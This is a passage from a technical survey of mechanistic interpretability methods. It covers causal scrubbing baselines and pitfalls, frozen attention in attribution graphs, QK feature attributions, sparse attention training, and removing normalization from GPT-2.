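4. Take A's activation from a random input on which A's check succeeds, such as (9, 2, 1), and B's from one on which B's check fails, such as (6, 1, 8). Take C's activation from any input.
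5. Apply the same rule further back. A should depend only on the first number, so the second and third numbers that reach A come from another random input.
6. Run D on this mixture and record the loss. Repeat for many reference inputs and average.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The hypothesis scored 88% with an added account of how the first two heads get their information, 84% with an account of the third head's inputs instead, and 72% with both. More detailed hypotheses tend to score lower because they permit more swaps. The hypothesis with both additions combined up to 51 different inputs in a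 single run.

The baseline for these scores was 4.30 nats, the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26 would have a loss of 0.57 nats and score 87%. The full hypothesis scored 72%, with a loss of 1.22 nats. That is worse than the constant guess, which a reader could not tell from the 72% alone. The hypothesis may still be largely right, because the scrubbed model stays very confident when it is wrong, and lowering its confidence would probably reduce the loss a great deal.

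*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses a much stricter baseline. The researchers studied a two-layer attention-only model at positions where induction is often useful. Replacing the outputs of its two induction heads with outputs from another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 nats, so the scale from 0% to 100% covers 0.053 nats. They started with the standard account, in which the heads form their queries and values from the current token's embedding and their keys from a previous-token head. They tested these three parts separately, then together.

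| What the induction heads may use from the first layer | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the standard account includes | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All heads, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with four heads left intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
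| As in the third row, but for queries, three heads treated as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the other three, so moderate errors in separate parts of an explanation compound. The researchers were not satisfied with the 91% hypothesis because it leaves four heads unexplained. They considered the 86% hypothesis more informative because it makes a specific claim about three of those heads. A hypothesis that permits no swaps would score 100%.

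The baseline matters here too. Measured against an ablated loss of 4 nats, the standard account would score 99% instead of 35%.

### False hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing can accept a false hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the task is to add several digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the final number, so causal scrubbing can swap that number at random. A quarter of the swaps turn 1 into −1 and reduce the error to 0. Another quarter turn −1 into 1 and increase it to 4. The rest change nothing, so the average error is still 2 and the hypothesis scores 100%.

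Such cancellation is more likely when the original model performs poorly, because the swaps have more room to improve it. Scheurer and colleagues recommend examining individual inputs. In this example, the absolute difference between the scrubbed and original errors averages 1. The discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also suggests using the worst swap the hypothesis permits instead of a random one. Always swapping in 1 would raise the average error to 3, and the score would fall to 75% against a baseline of shuffled answers, which have an error of 6.

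Scrubbing can also hide a problem by breaking up errors that normally occur together. If two parts of a model always make the same random error with variance $\sigma^2$, their sum has variance $4\sigma^2$. When scrubbing gives the parts activations from separate inputs, the variance is only $2\sigma^2$, and the scrubbed model may perform better than it should. Similarly, in the bracket model, sampling the pieces of one head's input separately raised the score from 77% to 84%, an improvement the researchers considered unjustified. Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever that changes the result most. The adversary could, for example, require those pieces to be sampled together.

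Worst-case tests also have a weakness, since their results depend on how hard one searches. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to remove subcomponents that their method had marked as unneeded. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 optimization steps, 3.84 after 80, and 25.3 after 160. They argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but that leaves open how many steps a good decomposition should withstand.

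None of these tests can detect certain errors. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which one a component detects. Scrubbing also cannot distinguish a part that checks whether $x_0>x_1$ from one that checks whether $1/x_0<1/x_1$ when all inputs are positive, unless the hypothesis describes the steps inside that part.

### What an average conceals

An average rise of 0.01 nats could mean that every prediction became slightly worse, or that one in a thousand became worse by 10 nats, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 22,000. A version of GPT-2 XL without normalization has such rare, extreme losses. They may not matter for a general account of how the model works, but they could undermine a safety claim about unusual inputs.

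Scores above 100% occur when a simplification performs better than the original, as several did in the modular addition model. This can happen when an explanation leaves out something that lowers the model's performance. In the IOI task, for example, some heads lower the logit of the right name. Omitting them raises the score, which can hide the absence of a useful component. A score of exactly 100% may therefore come from two omissions with opposite effects.

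### Comparing predictions input by input

Instead of comparing average losses, one can compare the two models' predictions on each input. The most complete comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token $t$ the probability $p_t$ and the simplified model gives it $q_t$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so errors on different inputs cannot cancel in the average. A simpler measure is how often the two models agree on the most probable token. For tasks with a right and a wrong answer, researchers often compare the difference between the logits of those two answers.

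Suppose there are only three possible tokens, A is correct, and B is the wrong answer of interest.

| Model | Probabilities of A, B, C | Change in loss | KL divergence | Top token | Logit difference, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.51 |
| Simplification 1 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 | 0 | 0.38 | A | 2.30 |
| Simplification 2 | 0.40, 0.41, 0.19 | +0.22 | 0.03 | B | −0.02 |
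| Simplification 3 | 0.05, 0.03, 0.92 | +2.30 | 1.54 | C | 0.51 |

Simplification 1 leaves the loss and the top token unchanged, although it almost eliminates B. Simplification 2 has a small KL divergence but gives a different answer. Simplification 3 preserves the logit difference exactly but puts nearly all the probability on C.

If the correct tokens followed the original model's probabilities, the average rise in loss would equal the average KL divergence. When the rise in loss is much smaller than the KL divergence, the simplified model has changed many predictions in ways that helped about as much as they hurt.

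In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing defended the use of loss by arguing that part of a model's behaviour may be random interference unrelated to why it performs well. An explanation that leaves out this noise has a poor KL divergence, but it might still be enough to predict whether the model's good performance will carry over to new data. This is a good argument when the aim is to explain performance, but it doesn't help someone who wants to predict the model's individual outputs, since the noise affects those too.

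A good KL score doesn't guarantee good answers either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared pairs of circuits on four language tasks. The circuit with the better KL score did worse on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Performance was measured by agreement with the original model's answers on three tasks and by accuracy on the fourth. Some mismatch with KL divergence is unavoidable, because a small shift in probability can change the top answer.

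The choice of ablation had a larger effect. In one experiment, the researchers randomly edited a published circuit for completing a sentence with a later year. Choosing between two edited circuits by KL divergence gave the worse one in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and in 53.4% under zero ablation, which is no better than chance. In those pairs, the chosen circuit gave a later year less often than the other, by an average of 1.2 percentage points under resampling and 25.5 under zero ablation. The comparison favours resampling somewhat, because the researchers also used resampling to measure how often each circuit gave a later year.

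### Whether any threshold can be defended

No fixed percentage threshold works for every model and task. On the bracket task, a constant guess scores 87%, which would pass an 80% threshold. The standard account of induction scores 35% or 99%, depending on the baseline. A threshold in nats doesn't require a baseline, but 0.01 nats is tiny for most language models and enormous for the modular addition model.

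A better approach is to compare the score with that of a much weaker explanation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with ones in which some parts keep their random starting values or stay close to them. Full training gave significantly better reconstructions in all 30 comparisons, but significantly better results in only 21 on a test of whether single units predict known concepts, and in only 20 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the study may have missed some real differences. Still, a high score means little if a partly random autoencoder scores nearly as high.

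*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) replaces a single threshold with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Two of the six published circuits it examines could lose 20% of their edges and still approximate the model almost as well. A faithfulness threshold alone would not have revealed these extra edges, because it does not limit a circuit's size.

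A few months after causal scrubbing was published, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind it, wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what "loss explained" meant. He thought it would have seemed reasonable to call an explanation "basically correct" if it scored 95%, but much lower scores could mean anything from "mostly right" to "useless". In a later review, he doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. He regarded the low scores as an important negative result and said they had led the team to give up interpretability research. For a small model, one researcher reported that the explanation of modular addition held up well under causal scrubbing.

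Both comments recommend judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail or distinguishing two mechanisms that produce the same answer. Such tests can also help set a threshold. If a team tries to predict a model's failures from twenty explanations, and only those that recovered more than 90% of the loss help, then 90% is a sensible threshold for the next explanation of that model, provided the baseline and purpose are the same.

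## Freezing attention patterns

A change in the input to an attention head can change both the values the head reads and the weights it gives them. Freezing the attention pattern holds the weights fixed, so the head's output changes only through the values. A researcher can then add up contributions exactly but can no longer explain why the head attended where it did.

### What becomes linear

Once we treat its recorded patterns as constants, an attention-only model without normalization is linear in its tokens, so we can group its paths by the token they start from:

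$$\mathrm{logits}_i=\sum_{j\le i} M_{ij}\,t_j ,$$

where $M_{ij}$ sums over every path from position $j$ to position $i$. The term $M_{ij}\,t_j$ is the exact contribution of token $j$, and the terms add up to the logits with nothing left over.

The three-token model from the folding example shows the error that freezing attention can cause when the text changes. On the input "a b", its head reads the values 1 and 2 with weights 1/4 and 3/4, so the logit for a is 1.75. Replacing the first token with c, whose value is 3, raises the logit to 2.25 if the weights stay frozen. But c also has a larger key than a, so the real model splits its attention evenly and the logit rises to 2.5. The frozen model predicts an increase of 0.5 when the true increase is 0.75.

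In deeper models, freezing also removes most of the ways heads can work together. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three: an earlier head can affect a later head's queries, keys or values. Only the effect on values survives freezing. Induction heads depend on keys that include information from a previous-token head, so a frozen model still copies the right token on the recorded text, but its equations no longer include the computation that made the induction head attend to that token.

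### Ablating a head while keeping the patterns

Freezing can also limit the effects of an ablation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to remove a head. A full ablation is an ordinary zero ablation, so everything after the head can respond to it. A pattern-preserving ablation first runs the model to save all attention patterns, then runs it again with the head's output set to zero and every pattern forced to its saved value. Later heads then read different values but attend to the same places as before.

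They used the second method to measure how much each head contributes to in-context learning, which they defined as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In most of their models, this difference settles at about 0.4 nats early in training. They ablated every head in twelve small models and found that almost all of the in-context learning in the attention-only models appeared to come from induction heads. Ablating most other heads increased the measured in-context learning, probably because some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge and from the context, so in-context learning can contribute more when the general knowledge is damaged.

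In an attention-only model, a pattern-preserving ablation has the same effect as subtracting from the logits every term that contains the head, apart from a rescaling by the final normalization. This equivalence fails in models with MLPs because removing a head might, for example, disable some neurons by shifting their usual input, even if the head carried no relevant information. Olsson and colleagues therefore treat their results for models with MLPs as only suggestive. They did not ablate heads in their larger models because the computation required grows faster than model size.

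Ablation with frozen attention patterns captures the effect of heads that move information, but very little of the effect of heads that direct that movement. Ablating the previous-token head in a two-layer model this way leaves the induction heads with the patterns it helped create, so they still copy correctly. A full ablation would disrupt those patterns. Comparing the damage from the two ablations therefore gives a rough measure of how much of the previous-token head's effect passes through later attention patterns.

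Researchers can also replace a recorded pattern with a rule. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes doing this in two-layer attention-only models. Making the previous-token head attend exactly one token back recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the head. For the induction head, the rule was to attend to the first token and to any token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. This recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. A recorded pattern would have recovered 100% in each case without explaining anything, so the 65% is more informative.

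### Attribution graphs

Freezing became part of a widely used method when Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes to reach one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and some error terms.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from a small number of active units. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors. The result, which they call a local replacement model, matches the original model's activations and logits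 exactly on that prompt.

The only nonlinear step left is the threshold above which each feature becomes active. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a plain sum,

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from it to feature $t$, through skip connections and through the OV circuits of heads. Each term is an edge of the graph. Without the freeze, the strength of an edge would itself depend on other features, and there would be no single correct way to divide the credit.

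In one example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly by changing where heads attend, which the graph can't represent.

### Two prompts on which the graphs fail

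Ameisen and colleagues write that frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. They give two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. One is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" token to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output itself. These edges indicate that the model produced "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but they don't explain why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than to other earlier words, such as "visiting" or "sad". The natural answer is that "Sally" came after "Aunt" earlier in the prompt, and the model has just read "Aunt" again. Earlier work had explained this step in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a regression here.

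The other example is a multiple-choice question that asks for the year in which World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the list and to a feature that fires on the text following "(B)", but it doesn't explain how the model picked 1945. The researchers found three features that seem to fire on correct answers in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features are crucial. They conjectured that heads at the end of the prompt look for a token marked as correct and copy the letter that goes with it. They could not rule out that the model instead tags "B" and "1945" as belonging together and then attends directly to the letter.

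Both failures occur where the model's main decision is which token to read from. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on case studies in which attention was not the crux, so the success of those studies doesn't show how often freezing is harmless. Researchers still accept this limitation for practical reasons. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generation model, and also treats the model's attention patterns as constants. It leaves explaining those patterns to future work as a separate, harder problem.

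### Why the interventions could not test the freeze

To check their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and measured the effects on later features and the output. In the acronym example, they reversed the sign of the features for each word in turn, and the features for the corresponding letter weakened as the graph predicted. But they held every attention pattern at its value from the undisturbed run, as they state. These experiments can therefore reveal a badly chosen feature or a wrong edge, but not an error due to freezing, because attention is frozen in both the experiments and the graphs.

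A test of the freeze has to let attention respond, so a researcher can make the same change twice, first with the recorded patterns and then with recomputed ones, and compare the effects on the output. In the three-token model, the effect was 0.5 with recorded patterns and 0.75 with recomputed ones, so freezing missed a third of it. If the two effects are close for the kinds of change the researcher cares about, the frozen graph is a reasonable guide to those changes. If they differ, the gap measures the total effect of the changes in attention, including any compensation by other heads.

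One could also change only the attention patterns. We would record the patterns on a second multiple-choice question, with the same layout but C as the right answer, and force them on the question about the war. If the model then answers C, the patterns determined the choice, and a graph that treats them as fixed omits the most important step.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

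Four months after the original method, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, proposed a way to put the missing step back. They work with the attention score before the softmax. It is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the stream at the query position and linear in the stream at the key position. If sparse autoencoders split the stream at each position into features with directions $v_f$ and activations $a_f$, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

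$$x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j=\sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\;v_f^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,v_g+\text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Kamath and colleagues call the terms of this sum QK attributions. Suppose a head at the second "Aunt" can attend to either of two earlier names, Sally or Bob. The table gives invented values of $v_f^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,v_g$ for each pair of features, treating the query's bias as a feature that is always on.

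| Query side | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" | Key feature "any name" |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (activation 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Bias (activation 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

"Sally" has both key features with activation 1, so its score is $2\times1\times1+1\times1\times0.5=2.5$. "Bob" has only the feature for names and scores 0.5. If we consider only these two positions and ignore the usual scaling, softmax gives Sally 88% of the attention. Without the feature for aunts and uncles, the two names would receive 50% each. The decomposition therefore identifies the pair of features that causes Sally to receive more attention than Bob.

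An explanation of a head's pattern is useful only if we know what the head did with it, so Kamath and colleagues also split each edge of the graph by head. The part of an edge from feature $s$ at position $p_s$ to feature $t$ at position $p_t$ that passes through attention is

$$\sum_h a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}W_O^hW_V^h\,v_s\big)\,A^h_{p_t p_s},$$

and each term is the loading of one head.

This split is impractical when the two features are many layers apart. With 12 heads per layer and a skip connection, a signal crossing ten layers can take $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, different sequences of heads and skips. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing a sparse autoencoder on the stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. However, an edge may now pass through a real MLP, which is not linear, so its strength may hold only for the particular prompt. They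 therefore give up some exactness in the MLPs to explain attention.

### What the interventions found

On the Aunt Sally prompt, one group of heads first carries information from "Aunt" to "Sally". Their attention scores come mostly from features for first names on the query side and features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. The heads that later carry "Sally" forward attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

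Kamath and colleagues tested this account by removing the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of selected heads and leaving those heads' values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. They had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because unfrozen heads compensate by attending to "Sally". This comparison is close to the missing test of the freeze, and suggests that experiments with frozen patterns can overstate how much a small set of heads matters.

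Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). A limited set of heads turns features for "small" into features for "large". Suppressing the features for "opposite" in these heads' queries made the model predict words similar in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing the features for adjectives in the keys had a similar but weaker effect.

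The results for the multiple-choice question support the earlier conjecture. Heads at the end of the prompt always tend somewhat to attend to correct answers, and they do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the features for correctness in the keys of option B and added them to option A or C, the model's answer changed. They still could not determine how the model recognizes 1945 as correct. The features for correctness seem to combine information about 1945 and the end of the war, but error terms obscure what other tokens contribute.

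The best argument for splitting edges by head comes from a simpler question that asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The model answers yes, or no if the question says red. In both cases, features on the word "banana" feed the features that decide the answer. Differences between the two sets of inputs don't explain why the answers differ, but different heads carry the information. One group of heads attends from the colour to the banana when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. Kamath and colleagues replaced a feature for yellow with one for red in the queries of both groups. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from yes to no. The experiment tests the explanation of attention directly because it let these heads' attention patterns change.

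The same heads help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the question. A graph that adds all heads together would have hidden this.

### What the scores leave unexplained

Softmax computes the attention to each position from the scores at all positions, so explaining one score doesn't fully explain the attention. Suppose the text about Sally and Bob also mentions an Aunt Mary, whose score is 2.5, the same as Sally's. Sally's score and all its terms stay the same, but her share of the attention falls from 88% to 47%. The bias, by contrast, appears in the list of terms but doesn't affect the choice between names, because it adds 0.5 to every name's score. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, including negative contributions, but have no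 automatic way to find the competing positions that matter.

A list of feature pairs also doesn't account for position. Rotary embeddings make the QK matrix depend on the distance between two tokens, so part of the attention score comes from information that isn't in the residual stream. In a text with several titles and names, "Sally" should attend to the most recent title, and the list doesn't explain how the head does this.

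The lists can also become very long. With 100 active features at each of two positions, one head has 10,000 pairs. Ameisen and colleagues warned of this growth, and also that a single behaviour may be spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) mentions a 2024 method by Wynrow and Sharkey that learns to keep only a few matching pairs.

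Other groups were quicker to adopt the original graphs than the repair. In a 2025 joint review by five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues count more than 7,000 graphs made on Neuronpedia, a public website, but note that nobody had yet reproduced the attention method on open models.

### Training a model to attend sparsely

Attention is easier to explain when each head attends to fewer tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) trains an existing model further until its heads attend to very few tokens. The method gives each pair of positions a gate that opens with a probability that depends on the query and key. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a chosen limit.

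The smallest GPT-2 ended with 0.22% of its gates open and a loss of about 3.50 nats, up from 3.48. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, ended with 0.44% open and a loss of about 2.29, up from 2.25. Because the gates act after the softmax, the weights no longer have to sum to one, and a head can read from no tokens. In GPT-2, each head reads from far less than one token per position on average.

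The sparse models have much smaller circuits. On a task that requires copying a letter sequence, 9 heads account for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the ordinary model. On the other tasks, the sparse models' circuits have 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between components. Draye and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model.

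They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2. To account for 90% of an average edge in an attribution graph, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys of those five heads, which agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for the French prompt.

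These reductions make attention easier to explain, but only in a new model, because Draye and colleagues changed the weights. A similar loss does not show that the new model works like the old one. The small increases in loss may also matter more than they seem to. If cutting training compute by a factor of ten raises the loss by 0.12 nats, a rise of 0.04 nats is equivalent to losing about half the compute. The method is therefore more useful to someone who can choose which model to deploy than to someone who has to explain a model already in use.

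### Tracing the cause of each attention decision

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, keep the original model and ask what caused each large attention weight. Their method, ACC++, needs one ordinary run and no transcoder. It works backwards from the heads that directly affect the answer:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends strongly.
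2. Write the stream at one of the two tokens as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Use the singular value decomposition of the head's QK matrix to find the directions that the head compares, and split each component's output along them. Each piece is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight after the softmax.
5. Remove the signals in order of importance, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.
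6. Repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote the removed signals.

ACC++ measures the attention weight after the softmax, so it accounts for competition between positions. In the Sally and Bob example, the bias would receive no credit because it raises both scores equally. The method also handles rotary embeddings by applying the rotation to the token vectors, so each head keeps a single QK matrix.

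ACC, an earlier version of ACC++, replaced the softmax with a linear approximation and chose components and directions separately. On the IOI task in Gemma-2 2B, ACC's graphs averaged 688 nodes and 7,086 edges, while those from ACC++ averaged 87 and 215. In the smallest GPT-2, the averages fell from 205 nodes and 639 edges to 85 and 154. This suggests that much of what a linear approximation of attention picks out does not affect where the head attends.

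The traces also show differences that freezing would hide. In GPT-2, one head copies the right name to the output whether that name comes first or second in the sentence. When the name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues' automatic labelling describes as "second item in a parallel pair", but when it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. With the patterns frozen, both cases would look like a head copying the name it attends to.

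A language model wrote these labels and another judged them, so they are suggestive at best. In a statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a label that fitted better than chance, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The threshold for attention is a rule of thumb. ACC++ can identify an MLP's output as the cause of an attention weight, but it does not trace what caused the MLP to produce that output. Attribution graphs do trace causes through the MLPs, but they take attention as given.

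## Holding normalization fixed or removing it

Attribution graphs freeze the divisor in each normalization layer along with the attention patterns. The divisor is only one number at each token position, but every component that writes to the residual stream changes it, and it rescales everything the next block reads.

### The one step that isn't linear

LayerNorm's mean subtraction, gain and shift all fold into the neighbouring weights, which leaves only the division. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and mean zero, the result is

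$$n(x)=\frac{x}{\sigma(x)},\qquad \sigma(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2}.$$

RMSNorm applies the same formula to vectors with any mean. (Both also add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero.)

Normalization is not linear. Doubling the input of a linear function doubles its output, but $n(2x)=n(x)$. A linear function also maps a sum of inputs to the sum of their outputs, and normalization does not. With two entries and RMSNorm, the vectors $(7,1)$ and $(1,7)$ both have a divisor of 5, so their outputs add up to $(1.6,1.6)$. Their sum is $(8,8)$, which has a divisor of 8 and an output of $(1,1)$. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes attention and MLP blocks as depending only on the direction of the stream, not its length.

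### Direct logit attribution and its error

To find out how much a head or neuron contributed to a logit, researchers often use direct logit attribution. They divide the component's output by the divisor recorded on that run and multiply by the unembedding. Write $r$ for the final stream, $c$ for the component's output and $w$ for the token's row of $W_U$, with the gain folded in. The attribution and the true direct effect of removing the component are

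$$\mathrm{DLA}(c)=\frac{w\cdot c}{\sigma(r)},\qquad \mathrm{DE}(c)=\frac{w\cdot r}{\sigma(r)}-\frac{w\cdot(r-c)}{\sigma(r-c)} .$$

The difference between them is

$$\mathrm{DE}(c)-\mathrm{DLA}(c)=\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r)}-\frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}\right)w\cdot(r-c).$$

The error therefore depends on how much the component changes the divisor and on what everything else contributes to the logit. In the table, the stream has two dimensions and the token's logit is the first entry of the normalized stream.

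| Rest of the stream | Component | Logit | Logit without the component | Direct logit attribution | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,7)$ | $(0.1,0)$ | 0.2195 | 0.2000 | 0.0200 | 0.0195 |
| $(1,1)$ | $(4,4)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | $(0,6)$ | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |

The small component $(0.1,0)$ hardly changes the divisor, so the two measures agree to within about 2%. The component $(4,4)$ points the same way as the rest of the stream. Direct logit attribution assigns it 80% of the logit, but removing it changes nothing because normalization scales the rest back up. The component $(0,6)$ is orthogonal to the token's unembedding direction, so its attribution is zero, yet its presence cuts the logit to a fifth by increasing the divisor.

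The advantage of freezing is that the attributions of all components add up to the logit. In the middle row, where the logit is 1, the rest of the stream gets 0.2 and the component gets 0.8, even though their direct effects are both zero. As with frozen attention, the sum describes one run and doesn't predict what would happen without a component.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error for every attention head in the smallest GPT-2, using the logit of the correct token in 1,000 texts. The average gap between the two measures was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error may be different for the difference between two logits, which many studies use. An error shared by all logits would count towards the 49%, but it would cancel in the difference and leave the model's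 probabilities unchanged.

Researchers can avoid the error at the final normalization layer by computing each component's direct effect exactly. Once they have recorded the final stream, they can do this with one subtraction and one more normalization per component, without running the model again.

### Removing normalization by fine-tuning

Dividing by the same constant for every token in every text is a more drastic simplification than freezing each token's own divisor. It makes the normalization layer linear, so its remaining weights fold into the next matrix.

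In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), Heimersheim observed that LayerNorm's divisor varies little between texts, except at the first token and end-of-text tokens. But replacing every divisor with its average at once broke the smallest GPT-2. Even with further training, the loss stayed far above 20 nats or stopped being a valid number. Replacing the divisors gradually during fine-tuning worked.

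Baroni and colleagues extended this method to all four sizes of GPT-2:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly with normalization in place, and keep track of the average divisor in each layer.
2. Replace the divisor before the first MLP with its average, train for a few steps while the loss recovers, and move on to the next MLP.
3. Do the same for the normalization that feeds the queries and keys, and then for the normalization that feeds the values.
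4. Replace the final divisor, just before the unembedding, and continue training.

For the smallest model, the replacements happened between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run on about 157 million tokens. A penalty pushed the final stream toward a similar standard deviation at every position. An earlier version without the penalty worked for the smallest model but not for larger ones.

The table compares the resulting models with controls that were fine-tuned by the same amount but kept their normalization. OpenWebText is a collection of web pages, and the fine-tuning used a separate part of it. The Pile is a more varied collection that includes code, and its filtered version leaves out sequences with tokens that never appear in OpenWebText.

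| Model | Control's loss on OpenWebText (nats) | Loss without normalization | Increase | Increase on the filtered Pile | Increase on the full Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.127 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 127.8 |

The controls matter because fine-tuning alone lowers the loss on OpenWebText. Removing normalization would look like an improvement if the result were compared only with the untouched GPT-2 Small, which has a loss of 3.101 there. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap with the controls, which suggests that normalization gives a small but lasting benefit. Heimersheim roughly estimated that a rise of 0.05 nats is like shrinking a model from 117 to 93 million parameters at the same training budget.

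On the full Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalization has a mean loss of 130 nats. Its median loss is 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the untouched model, and even the 99.9% range is similar. Baroni and colleagues traced the high mean to three sequences out of about 10,000. In each, the problem starts when a line break is followed by a character such as a tab or a form feed, in a combination absent from the fine-tuning data. The loss on single tokens then reaches as much as 5 million nats.

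Normal GPT-2 models can't have losses that large, because normalization fixes the length of the final vector, which limits every logit and therefore the loss. With a constant divisor there is no such limit, so an unusually long vector can produce an arbitrarily confident mistake. GPT-2 Large may have a milder form of the problem, since its loss increases by 0.127 nats on the full Pile but only 0.009 on the filtered version. The filtered results are reassuring about familiar text, but the filter removes the kind of text on which the largest model failed.

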